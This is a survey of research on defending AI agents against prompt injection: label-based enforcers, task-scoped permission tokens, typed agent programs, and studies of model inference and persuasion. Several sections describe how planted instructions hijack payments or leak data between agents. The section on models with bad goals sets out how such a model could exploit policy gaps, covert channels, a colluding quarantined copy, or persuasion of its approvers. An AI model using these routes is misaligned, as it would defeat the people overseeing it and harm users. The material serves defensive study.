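| Do everything on the to-do list in this email | The whole list |

The last task is hard because the user wants outside text to decide what the agent does, and so does an attacker who plants an instruction. The enforcer can detect only that untrusted text has led to an action, so a rule that blocks the attack also blocks the to-do list. A more capable model can't remove this conflict by planning better, so somebody has to decide that this particular list deserves trust.

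Hiding data can also make an agent base a decision on weaker evidence. In one test, a user asked an agent to change his bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted, but the agent could see the amounts. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The benchmark counted this as a success, and no untrusted text had influenced the action.

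### FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. AgentDojo simulates an office, a travel agency, a bank and a Slack workspace, with 97 user tasks and about 35 attacker goals. Each attack trial pairs a user task with an attacker goal and plants instructions in data the agent will read. Code then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

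With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES with its policies switched off reduced this to 21, because the agent could still open variables and obey what it found there. With the policies on, none succeeded. (AgentDojo's own scoring counted three, which Costa and colleagues rejected after checking them by hand.)

The labels in this test were unusually good. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company labelling its own data would have to guess which types attackers might use.

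Security cost a lot of completed tasks. These are the percentages that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on | Data-dependent share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

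FIDES scored 16 points lower than an unprotected agent on office tasks and about 46 points lower in both banking and Slack, where data-dependent tasks were most common. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocked these as intended.

In the travel setting, by contrast, tools could run after the agent had read untrusted data, as long as nothing confidential leaked, so the policies didn't lower the ordinary agent's score. FIDES did worse because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES beat an ordinary agent under the same policies by about 8 points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. Both models are now several generations old, and poor planning has since come to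 lower performance less.

### Counting the approvals

Comparing FIDES with an unprotected agent may be unfair to FIDES, because many real products require a person's approval before each consequential action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much an agent can do without asking for approval. Its two metrics are the number of approvals the agent needs across the tasks it completes, and the share of tasks it completes with at most $k$ approvals each, where $k = 0$ means no approvals.

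They also built Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs to. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which makes that data trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

These are the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-5:

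| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels, asks only when a call breaks policy | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed twice as many tasks on its own as the ordinary agent and needed about a seventh as many approvals. These gains depended on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks on its own, fewer than FIDES's 50.3%. Running a banking task with GPT-4o also cost about 3.9 cents with Prudentia, compared with 0.4 cents for the ordinary agent with labels.

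Kolluri and colleagues ran a second test of Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use web browsers. Prudentia stopped every attack without requesting any approvals. But the user's only tasks were posting a comment or upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to read untrusted text.

The count of approvals assumes that the person answers correctly each time. A wrong answer can do more harm with endorsement, because a user who endorses an email without noticing a hidden instruction has approved everything the agent does because of that instruction. Fewer questions might make people read more carefully, but the experiment didn't test this because it used no real users. Labels also replace only the approvals that guard against attackers. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels don't catch a model that misunderstands the request.

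### Agents that remember

Many agents keep information from one request to the next, so an attack encountered during one request can take effect during a later one. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the agent may send the money to the attacker even though it does exactly what the user asked.

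The SPA system makes the model write a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan is a short program in a language that allows only six kinds of step. SPA saves each result with its label, and later plans can refer to a saved result by its description, but the model never sees the result itself. On Tuesday the account number is still labeled untrusted, so a policy that requires trusted details for payments will block the transfer.

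SPA also handles the implicit flows that Denning described, because a checker can examine both branches of a short program. If a plan tests a confidential value and then acts on the result, SPA treats everything inside the "if" as confidential too.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. They also split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into a conversation of two to five requests, so that later steps depended on saved results.

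| Test | Tasks completed without labels | Tasks completed with labels | Attacks that succeeded without labels | Attacks that succeeded with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Conversations | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

On this evidence, the labels cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half and prevented very few attacks. All the versions wrote their plan before reading anything, which had probably removed most of the danger. The attacks were also a poor test of memory. Even when Girrens and Wang let the model see the saved results directly, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. They acknowledge that the benchmark hardly tests delayed attacks, which SPA's labels are meant to stop.

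AgentDojo has become too easy to show much about current models. In a 2026 test of agents working in teams, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 AgentDojo attacks with no defence, while the older GPT-4.1 fell for 36% of them. A new defence with a 0% attack success rate on GPT-5.5 has therefore not stopped any attack that would have succeeded without it. Current models may still be vulnerable to prompt injection, because a real attacker can keep changing the attack until it works.

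### Getting past a blocked action

An agent that stops whenever a label blocks it will fail many tasks it could have finished safely another way. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that responds to a blocked call with a list of permitted ways forward. The agent may have to complete an earlier step, such as getting a manager's sign-off. It may be able to get approval for this one call, or pass the data through a trusted program that removes the sensitive parts. It can also do the risky reading in a temporary copy of itself.

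Suppose a support agent has to read a complaint on a public website and then update an internal database. If it read the page directly, its prompt would become untrusted and it could no longer write to the database. Instead it makes a copy of itself, which starts with the same labels, and fixes the form of the answer in advance: a ticket number, a severity from a short list, and the name of a component. The copy reads the page, fills in the form and is deleted. If the system's owner has decided to trust answers of that form, the original keeps its labels and can update the database. A hijacked copy could still give a false severity, and deleting a copy doesn't undo anything it did to other systems.

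APPA checks a call against the label the agent will have after the call. This matters for tools that both read and send data, such as one in the tests that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single operation. Before the call, the agent has read nothing confidential, so a check on its current label would allow the email.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested three 2026 models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They left out the AgentDojo benchmark because current models already resist its attacks without added defences. On AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks, agents using APPA completed 64% to 77% of the tasks, and no attack succeeded in 720 trials. On Bench-Corp, the team's own set of 20 longer office jobs, they completed 87% to 91%, and no attack succeeded in 600 trials. With enforcement switched off, agents completed 90% to 92.5% of the Bench-Corp jobs, but 30%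 to 39.5% of the attacks succeeded.

Security therefore barely reduced the share of jobs completed on Bench-Corp, mainly because of the ways forward. GPT-5.6 Luna completed only 35% of the jobs without the suggested remedies, and 56.5% without the temporary copies.

The comparison with FIDES is weaker evidence. Two versions of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp jobs and let through 26% to 35% of the attacks. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for both versions, and those policies left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exactly who may receive a file. The 1,320 trials also reuse 44 task designs, so they are much less varied than 1,320 separately designed tasks would be.

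### Outsiders who simply ask

An outsider can sometimes get private information from an agent without hijacking it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that hold someone's private records, such as a medical diagnosis, against outsiders who try to get them through ordinary requests. One existing defence was a long prompt that told the model to check identities and obtain consent. With this prompt, the assistant leaked between 44% and 76% of the protected items under the paper's three new attacks. The model itself had to recognise when a message was a request for information, and it skipped the checks when it failed to do so.

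Their system, FlowSeal, moves that decision out of the agent's model. Code intercepts every outgoing call and tracks which protected records the agent has read. If the recipient isn't authorised, a separate model compares those records with the proposed message and allows or blocks it. The agent can't skip this step. A DeepSeek-V3.2 agent running under FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of protected items across eight kinds of attack. Under one of these attacks, removing the interceptor raised the leak rate from 0.5% to 28.4%.

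FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, against 75.9% for the best of the older defences. In a test where the agent should have shared records because their owner would have agreed, FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of them, while the older defences delivered between 61% and 86%. Shim and colleagues found that the agent asked for consent less often.

The separate model performs declassification, and nobody has proved that it judges correctly. The proof for FlowSeal shows that protected information can't reach an unauthorised person unless this model makes a mistake. Replacing the model with a rule that always blocks would remove this exception, but in the tests the agent completed no harmless tasks under that rule.

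### When agents give each other instructions

Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents that each use CaMeL, a version of the dual-model pattern in which the planning model writes a program before it sees any data.

In one test, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. Both the coordinator and the database agent kept the data away from their planning models. But the coordinator's message included text that an attacker had planted in the database, and the notification agent treated the message as an instruction from its user. It sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the colleague. The notification agent had permission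 to send email, and it received no indication that part of its instructions came from an untrusted source.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any team where one agent can include results in its instructions to another, a single tool that returns untrusted data makes the team vulnerable, even if each agent is secure alone. Their remedy splits every message into instructions, which the planning model sees, and data, which arrive in variables it can't read. The enforcer rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

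They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams, with five models and 949 attack trials per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with each agent secured separately, and none with the two-part messages. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, securing each agent separately lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, and the new messages lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, these two losses were 13.4 points and less than 1 point. The tests covered only which tools an attacker could make the agents use, and the teams had no rules about where data could go.

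### What the guarantee assumes

The enforcer in these systems applies its rules the same way every time, but the labels have to be right. FIDES takes the permitted readers of an email from its address lines, although somebody may have forwarded it since. Microsoft's GitHub tools label everything in a private project as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private project, any instruction hidden in the email is labeled as trusted too.

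The enforcer also treats everything in the prompt as an influence on whatever the model writes, so if an agent has read one confidential file, the enforcer labels even an unrelated message confidential. Costa and colleagues describe a less restrictive method by Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and colleagues. It looks for a smaller set of documents that would lead to a similar answer and has the model write the answer again from those alone, so the new answer needs only their labels.

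Even with perfect labels, FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. It stops the agent from putting confidential data into a call that outsiders can see, but they can still learn something from which calls the agent makes, or in what order. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference impractical, because an agent that had read anything confidential could then do almost nothing that outsiders might notice.

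### If the model has bad goals

Prompt injection works by getting text into the prompt, so keeping untrusted text out removes the attacker's influence. But a model with bad goals of its own could do harm without such text. At the start of a task, its prompt contains only the user's request and the developer's instructions, all labeled trusted, so the trusted-action rule would let it delete the user's whole mailbox.

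The permitted-reader rule still helps, because anything the model writes carries the labels of everything it has read. If the enforcer applies this rule to every email, the model can't copy a confidential file into an email to a stranger. But Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data if either rule is satisfied, and Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages does the same, so an agent with a trusted prompt may send confidential data to anyone. Requiring only one rule is sensible if the model is honest, because the user presumably wanted the data sent. A developer who doubts the model's goals would have to require both rules and approve many more releases by hand.

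The model could also exploit the gap FIDES leaves in confidentiality. Suppose it has read a secret key in a trusted file, and a web search has returned many public links, each hidden in its own variable. It can fetch any of them because their contents are public. As with the list of approved addresses, its choice of links can reveal the key to anyone who can see the requests. An outside attacker would struggle to use this route, because the planning model hasn't read anything the attacker wrote.

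The quarantined model also gives less protection if it is a copy of the planning model, as it was in the FIDES experiments. Both copies might have the same bad goals, and the quarantined copy could answer "yes" whenever that would give the planning model an excuse to act.

APPA comes closest to covering this case, because its proofs treat the model as untrusted. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that even a hostile model can't forge an approval, reuse an old one, or obtain a release that no approver had the power to grant. The proofs don't cover covert channels, and an approver may still make a mistake.

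None of these labels record what the user asked for. An agent asked to book a flight can also cancel the user's hotel reservation if the policy allows cancellations and nothing untrusted has entered its prompt.

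## Experiments that grant permissions task by task

Different tasks need different permissions, so an agent's permissions have to change from task to task to fit the work. Several research teams have built systems in which the model proposes an action and a separate layer decides whether the action is allowed for the current task.

### How AgentCap issues a permission

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, put this layer between the agent and its tools. The agent can't use a tool until it obtains a token, a short-lived signed message that permits one action on one resource. Their sample banking policy handles a payment like this:

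1. The agent proposes a call that sends money, and picks a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine outside the model checks seven conditions. The tool must be in the catalogue, and the policy must allow that purpose. The agent must not be under suspension, and its trust score must be high enough. It must already hold a permission to check the balance, and no permission that the policy forbids combining with this one. The recipient must come from a trusted source.
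3. If all seven hold, the engine issues a token for one call within 30 seconds.
4. A gateway checks the token again, including its signature, expiry time and remaining calls, and passes the call to the bank.

The recipient check guards against prompt injection. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and a transaction record contains planted text with a thief's account number. Paying bills is a permitted purpose, but the number appears only in untrusted text, so the engine blocks the payment. The declared purpose gives much less protection, because the model supplies it and a hijacked agent can label a fraudulent transfer as a bill payment.

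The trust score starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value after each refusal or suspicious result. Three in a row suspend the agent. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for a payment, so with these defaults, a single refusal would stop the agent from paying anyone until 79 normal results had restored the score.

A supervising agent can pass part of its permission to a worker agent. If the supervisor's token covers action $a$ on resource $r$, with $b$ calls, expiry time $e$ and $d$ further delegations, the worker's token must satisfy

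$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d.$$

Each condition compares one worker with the supervisor, so two workers could each get the full number of calls unless the gateway also keeps a shared count.

### What AgentCap stopped and what it cost

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack trials built on 17 user tasks. They ran each setting once.

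| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, ordinary agent | Successful attacks, AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, ordinary agent | Tasks completed under attack, AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

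With no attack, AgentCap lowered the completion rate by 3 to 12 percentage points. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o needed only a written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. In the others, the policy left an argument unprotected or didn't mark the field containing the attacker's text.

A smaller scripted test compared AgentCap with tokens limited only by time and number of calls. Those tokens let eight calls through before reaching the limit. AgentCap let the legitimate work finish and blocked all three malicious calls.

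### "Refund this order"

Suppose an employee of an online shop is looking at order 4417, for a $38 lamp, and tells an agent to "refund this order". The request contains neither the order number nor the price. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that limits permissions to specific amounts and account numbers. It recommends that agents resolve references like "this order" before submitting the task, because otherwise the system has to stop and ask the user.

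Once the order number is known, the task needs two permissions:

| | Reading | Paying |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Order 4417 | The card that paid for order 4417 |
| Number of calls | One | One |
| Limit | That record only | $38 |
| Where the limit comes from | The employee's screen | The price field of the record |

The enforcer can't fill in the second permission until the agent has used the first. In AgentCap's policy language, the developer would make reading the order a prerequisite for paying. The developer would also mark the price and card fields as trusted and the customer's note as untrusted. If the note contains "please send the refund to my new account", the engine rejects that account.

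The payment needs both a limit on the number of calls and a cap on the amount per call. With $n$ payments of at most $m$ dollars each, the shop can lose at most $nm$ dollars. AgentCap's budget limits only the number of calls, so a one-call token with no cap on the amount could empty the account. None of AgentCap's seven conditions rules out a second token for the same refund, so the enforcer would also have to record that order 4417 has been refunded.

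If the shop has 2,000 refundable orders averaging $50, an agent with standing permission to refund any of them could cost the shop $100,000, while an agent with permission for only this task could cost it at most $38.

### What a type checker can reject in advance

AgentCap examines each call as the agent makes it. In another approach, the agent writes a whole program, and a type checker examines it before any of it runs. Types are commonly used to prevent errors such as adding a number to a name. In some languages, a type also records what a piece of code may do to the outside world.

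*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents Elba, a system of this kind built in Haskell. In the main example, an agent compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The agent gets functions for searching DBLP, fetching an entry, and adding an entry to a file. A fetched entry has a special type that the agent's code can't create, and the function that adds entries to the file accepts only that type. The agent can sort and filter entries freely, but a program that tries to add an invented entry fails the check, and the model has to try again. Across 100 topics, none of Elba's 925 citations were false, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

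Zhou and colleagues also prove a general theorem. If a language guarantees some property for every program that passes its checker, the guarantee still holds when those programs call agents that write further programs, as long as each new program passes too. The proof replaces every call to an agent with an ordinary function that fetches the model's program, checks it and runs it. The result is an ordinary program, so the original guarantee covers it. The proof allows the model to write any program.

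*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Scala, a language whose types can list the capabilities a value can use. Its system, TACIT, wraps secret files in a container. The agent's code may transform the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities, which therefore can't print, save or send anything. A trusted model on the user's own machine can summarise a secret file, but the summary stays wrapped too, so the agent sees only a row of asterisks where the user sees the summary.

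Both systems leave some restrictions until the program runs:

| Restriction | When the system checks it |
|---|---|
| The program performs only approved kinds of action | Before running |
| Bibliography entries come from DBLP | Before running |
| Code that handles secret text has no way to send it | Before running |
| The program can't keep file access after the approved block of code ends | Before running |
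| A file lies inside the approved folder | While running |
| A website is on the approved list | While running |

For the refund, the checker could enforce more than AgentCap's catalogue does. A library could define a "refund" type that contains a price and a card, and let only the order lookup create it. The agent could then pay out a refund but not create one itself. Zhou and colleagues list one-time permissions as a possible extension, so for now the payment function would have to check that each refund is paid only once. By contrast, the payment function of the banking interface in TACIT's tests accepts any recipient and any amount.

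In TACIT's main security test, no secrets leaked in 131 trials with either of two models. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in eleven. On a customer-service benchmark, three models' task completion rates were 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they used ordinary tool calls. This shows that models can write typed programs, but it doesn't show whether they can work within narrow permissions, because the benchmark's functions accept any order number.

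Elba's results suggest that agents complete fewer tasks when their permissions are narrow. Its policy for AgentDojo's Slack setting lowered an agent's privileges to those of whatever source it had read. When there were no attacks, four models completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with this policy and 14 to 18 without it. CaMeL, which has the model plan before it reads any data, completed only 4 to 6 with its own policies on.

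All four models resisted every ordinary attack even without the policy. One was GPT-5.4, which had failed to resist a third of the AgentDojo attacks in Suresh and Gao's test, where it ran without reasoning. Zhou and colleagues therefore forced the agents that read planted text to obey it. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without the policy, and none succeeded with it.

The guarantees also depend on the checker. Scala's basic system for tracking capabilities has machine-checked proofs, and *Classifying Capabilities* (2026) adds one for an extended version. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted form of Scala that agents must use still needs its own proof. TACIT doesn't cover timing channels, and its guarantee weakens when the agent starts an outside program.

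### Who writes the policy

Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies by hand and froze them before testing. They worked from the benchmark's tools and task descriptions, so they knew what the agents would have to do, whereas a company knows its tools but not its future requests. Handwritten rules can also contain mistakes. AgentCap's analyser found that a customer-service policy could never issue the permission to delete a customer, because two of its rules conflicted.

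A model could write the policy from each request instead. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured the errors on 100 office tasks from an invented company, using a list of 15 permissions:

| Policy writer | Tasks with an unneeded permission | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the job | 23% | 21% |
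| Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples | 42% | 11% |

Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks while keeping its precision at 0.90 or more. Neither model met that standard at any setting. The small model combined with fixed limits for each department still removed 84% of the risk-weighted access that agents would have had with every permission, compared with 28% for the department limits alone. Some of the removed access was needed for the tasks. The permissions were also broad. "Read the database" would be a correct answer for the refund, and it covers every order in the shop.

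Larger models also make both kinds of error. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which frontier models withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it didn't need. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), which studies general access control rather than agents, found that a model asked directly for policies got fewer than one in six completely right. In most of the failures, it produced no policy at all.

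*Aletheia* (2026) looks for unneeded permissions by running a coding task twice from the same starting files, once with a permission and once without it, and applying the same tests to both results. Running the task twice is practical for a rule that a team will use many times, but not for a single refund.

### When the policy writer reads untrusted text

If the policy writer reads a customer's email asking for a refund, the customer can influence the agent's permissions. Noyan acknowledges that a classifier will grant too much access if an attacker has altered the task description.

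Some tasks, such as carrying out an emailed to-do list, depend on outside text. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write rules from the user's request alone, then propose changes after each tool result. A solver, which is ordinary software for checking logical statements, compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

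$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other change needs approval. A planted instruction can fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't add a permission unless the approver agrees. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, only 6% of changes needed approval. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% even when the system approved every change, and to zero when a person reviewed the rules.

The solver checks only whether a new policy allows more than the old one, not whether it is right. In Shi and colleagues' to-do example, the policy at one point allows Slack messages to anyone, until the agent looks up the user's name and the rules narrow to that name. If an attacker got his own name into the rules instead, they would still narrow, so the change would take effect without approval.

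Model-written rules can also be too strict. When Suresh and Gao compared Progent with AgentCap using GPT-4o, agents completed 68% of AgentDojo's tasks under Progent and 78% under AgentCap's handwritten policies, with no attacks in either case. Progent's rules often allowed only the values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls.

### Misusing a permission that fits the task

An agent that writes its own tools needs limits that don't depend on a list of tools. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) checks permissions whenever any tool accesses a file, a network or another resource, so a new tool can change what the agent is able to request without changing what it may affect.

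Such checks don't help when the task permits the harmful action. The refund agent can still pay $38 for a lamp that arrived in perfect condition, because the permission limits the payment but doesn't establish whether the customer is owed a refund. Shi and colleagues place attacks of this kind outside Progent's scope. They removed two from AgentDojo that steer an agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Suresh and Gao restored both, and neither attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 under AgentCap.

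Those attacks come from outsiders. None of these experiments gave a capable model both a harmful goal of its own and a permission that fit its task. Zhou and colleagues came closest by forcing agents to obey planted text, but that text mostly called for actions the user hadn't requested. A model with its own harmful goal could do the requested work in a harmful way.

Narrow permissions would at least slow such a model down. If the shop handles 40 refunds a day at an average of $50, an agent that misuses every one can cost the shop $2,000 a day. It would take 50 days to lose the $100,000 that a standing permission exposes all at once, and the shop might notice before then.

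Coding has no equivalent of the $38 cap. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that permission to fix a failing test shouldn't include permission to change the pipeline that builds and releases the software. It adds that nobody has tested run-time policy checks in software repositories, where the documentation is full of real commands. Even permission to edit one function lets the agent plant a flaw in it, and the damage depends on who later runs the code.

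## Tests of what capable models can infer, persuade and break

A cap on refunds protects a shop only while the agent has no other way to get money out. Boundaries like this rest on three assumptions that become harder to rely on as models improve: that the agent can't work out information it isn't allowed to read, that the people who read its output decide for themselves, and that whatever enforces the boundary can withstand the agent's attacks.

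### Guessing what a permission hides

Suppose an office assistant may read an employee's calendar and lunch orders but not her medical file. One employee in 1,000 has a certain heart condition, so a blind guess that she has it would almost certainly be wrong. But the assistant notices that she orders low-salt lunches, has the same appointment every month and has cancelled a skiing trip. In this invented case, each clue is ten times as common among people with the condition as among people without it. If the clues are independent, the odds become

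$$\frac{1}{999} \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 \approx 1,$$

or about an even chance. A fourth clue of the same strength would raise the chance to 91%. The enforcer worked correctly throughout, because the assistant may read all these items and never asked for the file.

In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer a writer's age, location and occupation from indirect clues, as described in *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026). Researchers have since used such guesses to test methods of anonymising text. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026), a model guesses the writer's attributes before and after the text is anonymised. The model uses meaning, context and style as well as explicit identifiers, so deleting names and addresses removes only part of the evidence.

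Models can also work out who wrote something. Scientific reviewers often receive papers without the authors' names. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) compared how well people and models could pick an anonymised paper's author from candidates in closely related fields. Human researchers chose correctly 11% of the time and models 42%. A reviewer who relied on the model would guess much better than before, but would still be wrong more often than right.

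Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an agent full internet access and pseudonymous profiles and conversations. It identified users of the discussion site Hacker News, and people who had taken part in Anthropic's AI-led interviews, with high precision. This means that it was usually right when it named somebody, though it may have failed to name many others. The work would have taken a dedicated human investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues also designed a method for matching people across two collections of text:

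1. A model extracts details that might identify each person.
2. A search finds the most similar people in the other collection.
3. A model compares the best candidates and rejects poor matches.

Older methods needed structured data, such as tables of film ratings, but this one works on ordinary writing. Customer records without names may be fairly safe with an agent that can read nothing else but unsafe with one that can also search the web, so an agent's internet access matters when setting its permissions.

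Developers sometimes withhold a fact by removing it from a model's training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on the distances between known cities and one unnamed city. The model could then state that the unnamed city was Paris, although none of the fine-tuning documents identified it. Such inferences were unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

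An agent's own messages can also reveal private information. In *InferPriv* (2026), an assistant drafts a reply using what it remembers about its user. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, receives only the reply and makes up to three guesses about the sender. Each guess must name an underlying attribute, such as a diagnosis, so "asks for a lower-sodium meal" doesn't count. One version of the assistant is instructed to include only the personal details that the recipient needs. But a caterer needs to know that the meal should be low in sodium, so even an assistant that follows this instruction perfectly may reveal the diagnosis. A person who approves the message might not notice, because the text only mentions a meal request.

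No model, however capable, can infer a secret from data that would be the same whatever the secret was. For example, a model that can't observe a randomly generated 256-bit key or anything that depends on it has a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of guessing it. But a diagnosis or a planned merger affects calendars, travel bookings and many other records. Withholding data therefore protects passwords and keys much better than it protects facts about people and businesses.

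A designer can remove some of the clues to who wrote a text. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that identifies who wrote news articles by combining measurements of style with a model's reasoning. Using that reasoning to guide a rewrite made the writer harder to identify while preserving the meaning. A more capable model may still find clues that this agent missed.

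### Persuading the reader

Many boundaries place a person between the agent's output and its effect on the world, such as the owner who sends an assistant's drafts, the user who approves a payment or the reader of an oracle's answer.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models persuade people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three of its four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without knowing which, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

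| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

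The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

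This suggests that an enforcer could usefully cap the length and frequency of the messages an agent sends to the person who approves its actions. But the cap would only bring the agent down to the level of a coached elite debater, who is still much better at arguing than most people.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

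Most of these effects faded. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations. This fading is less reassuring about approvals than about political opinions, because an agent needs to persuade someone only once to get a payment through.

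### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during more ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- The second used an unmodified chatbot.
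- The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. (The 21 points aren't comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' results, which are average movements on a 100-point scale.)

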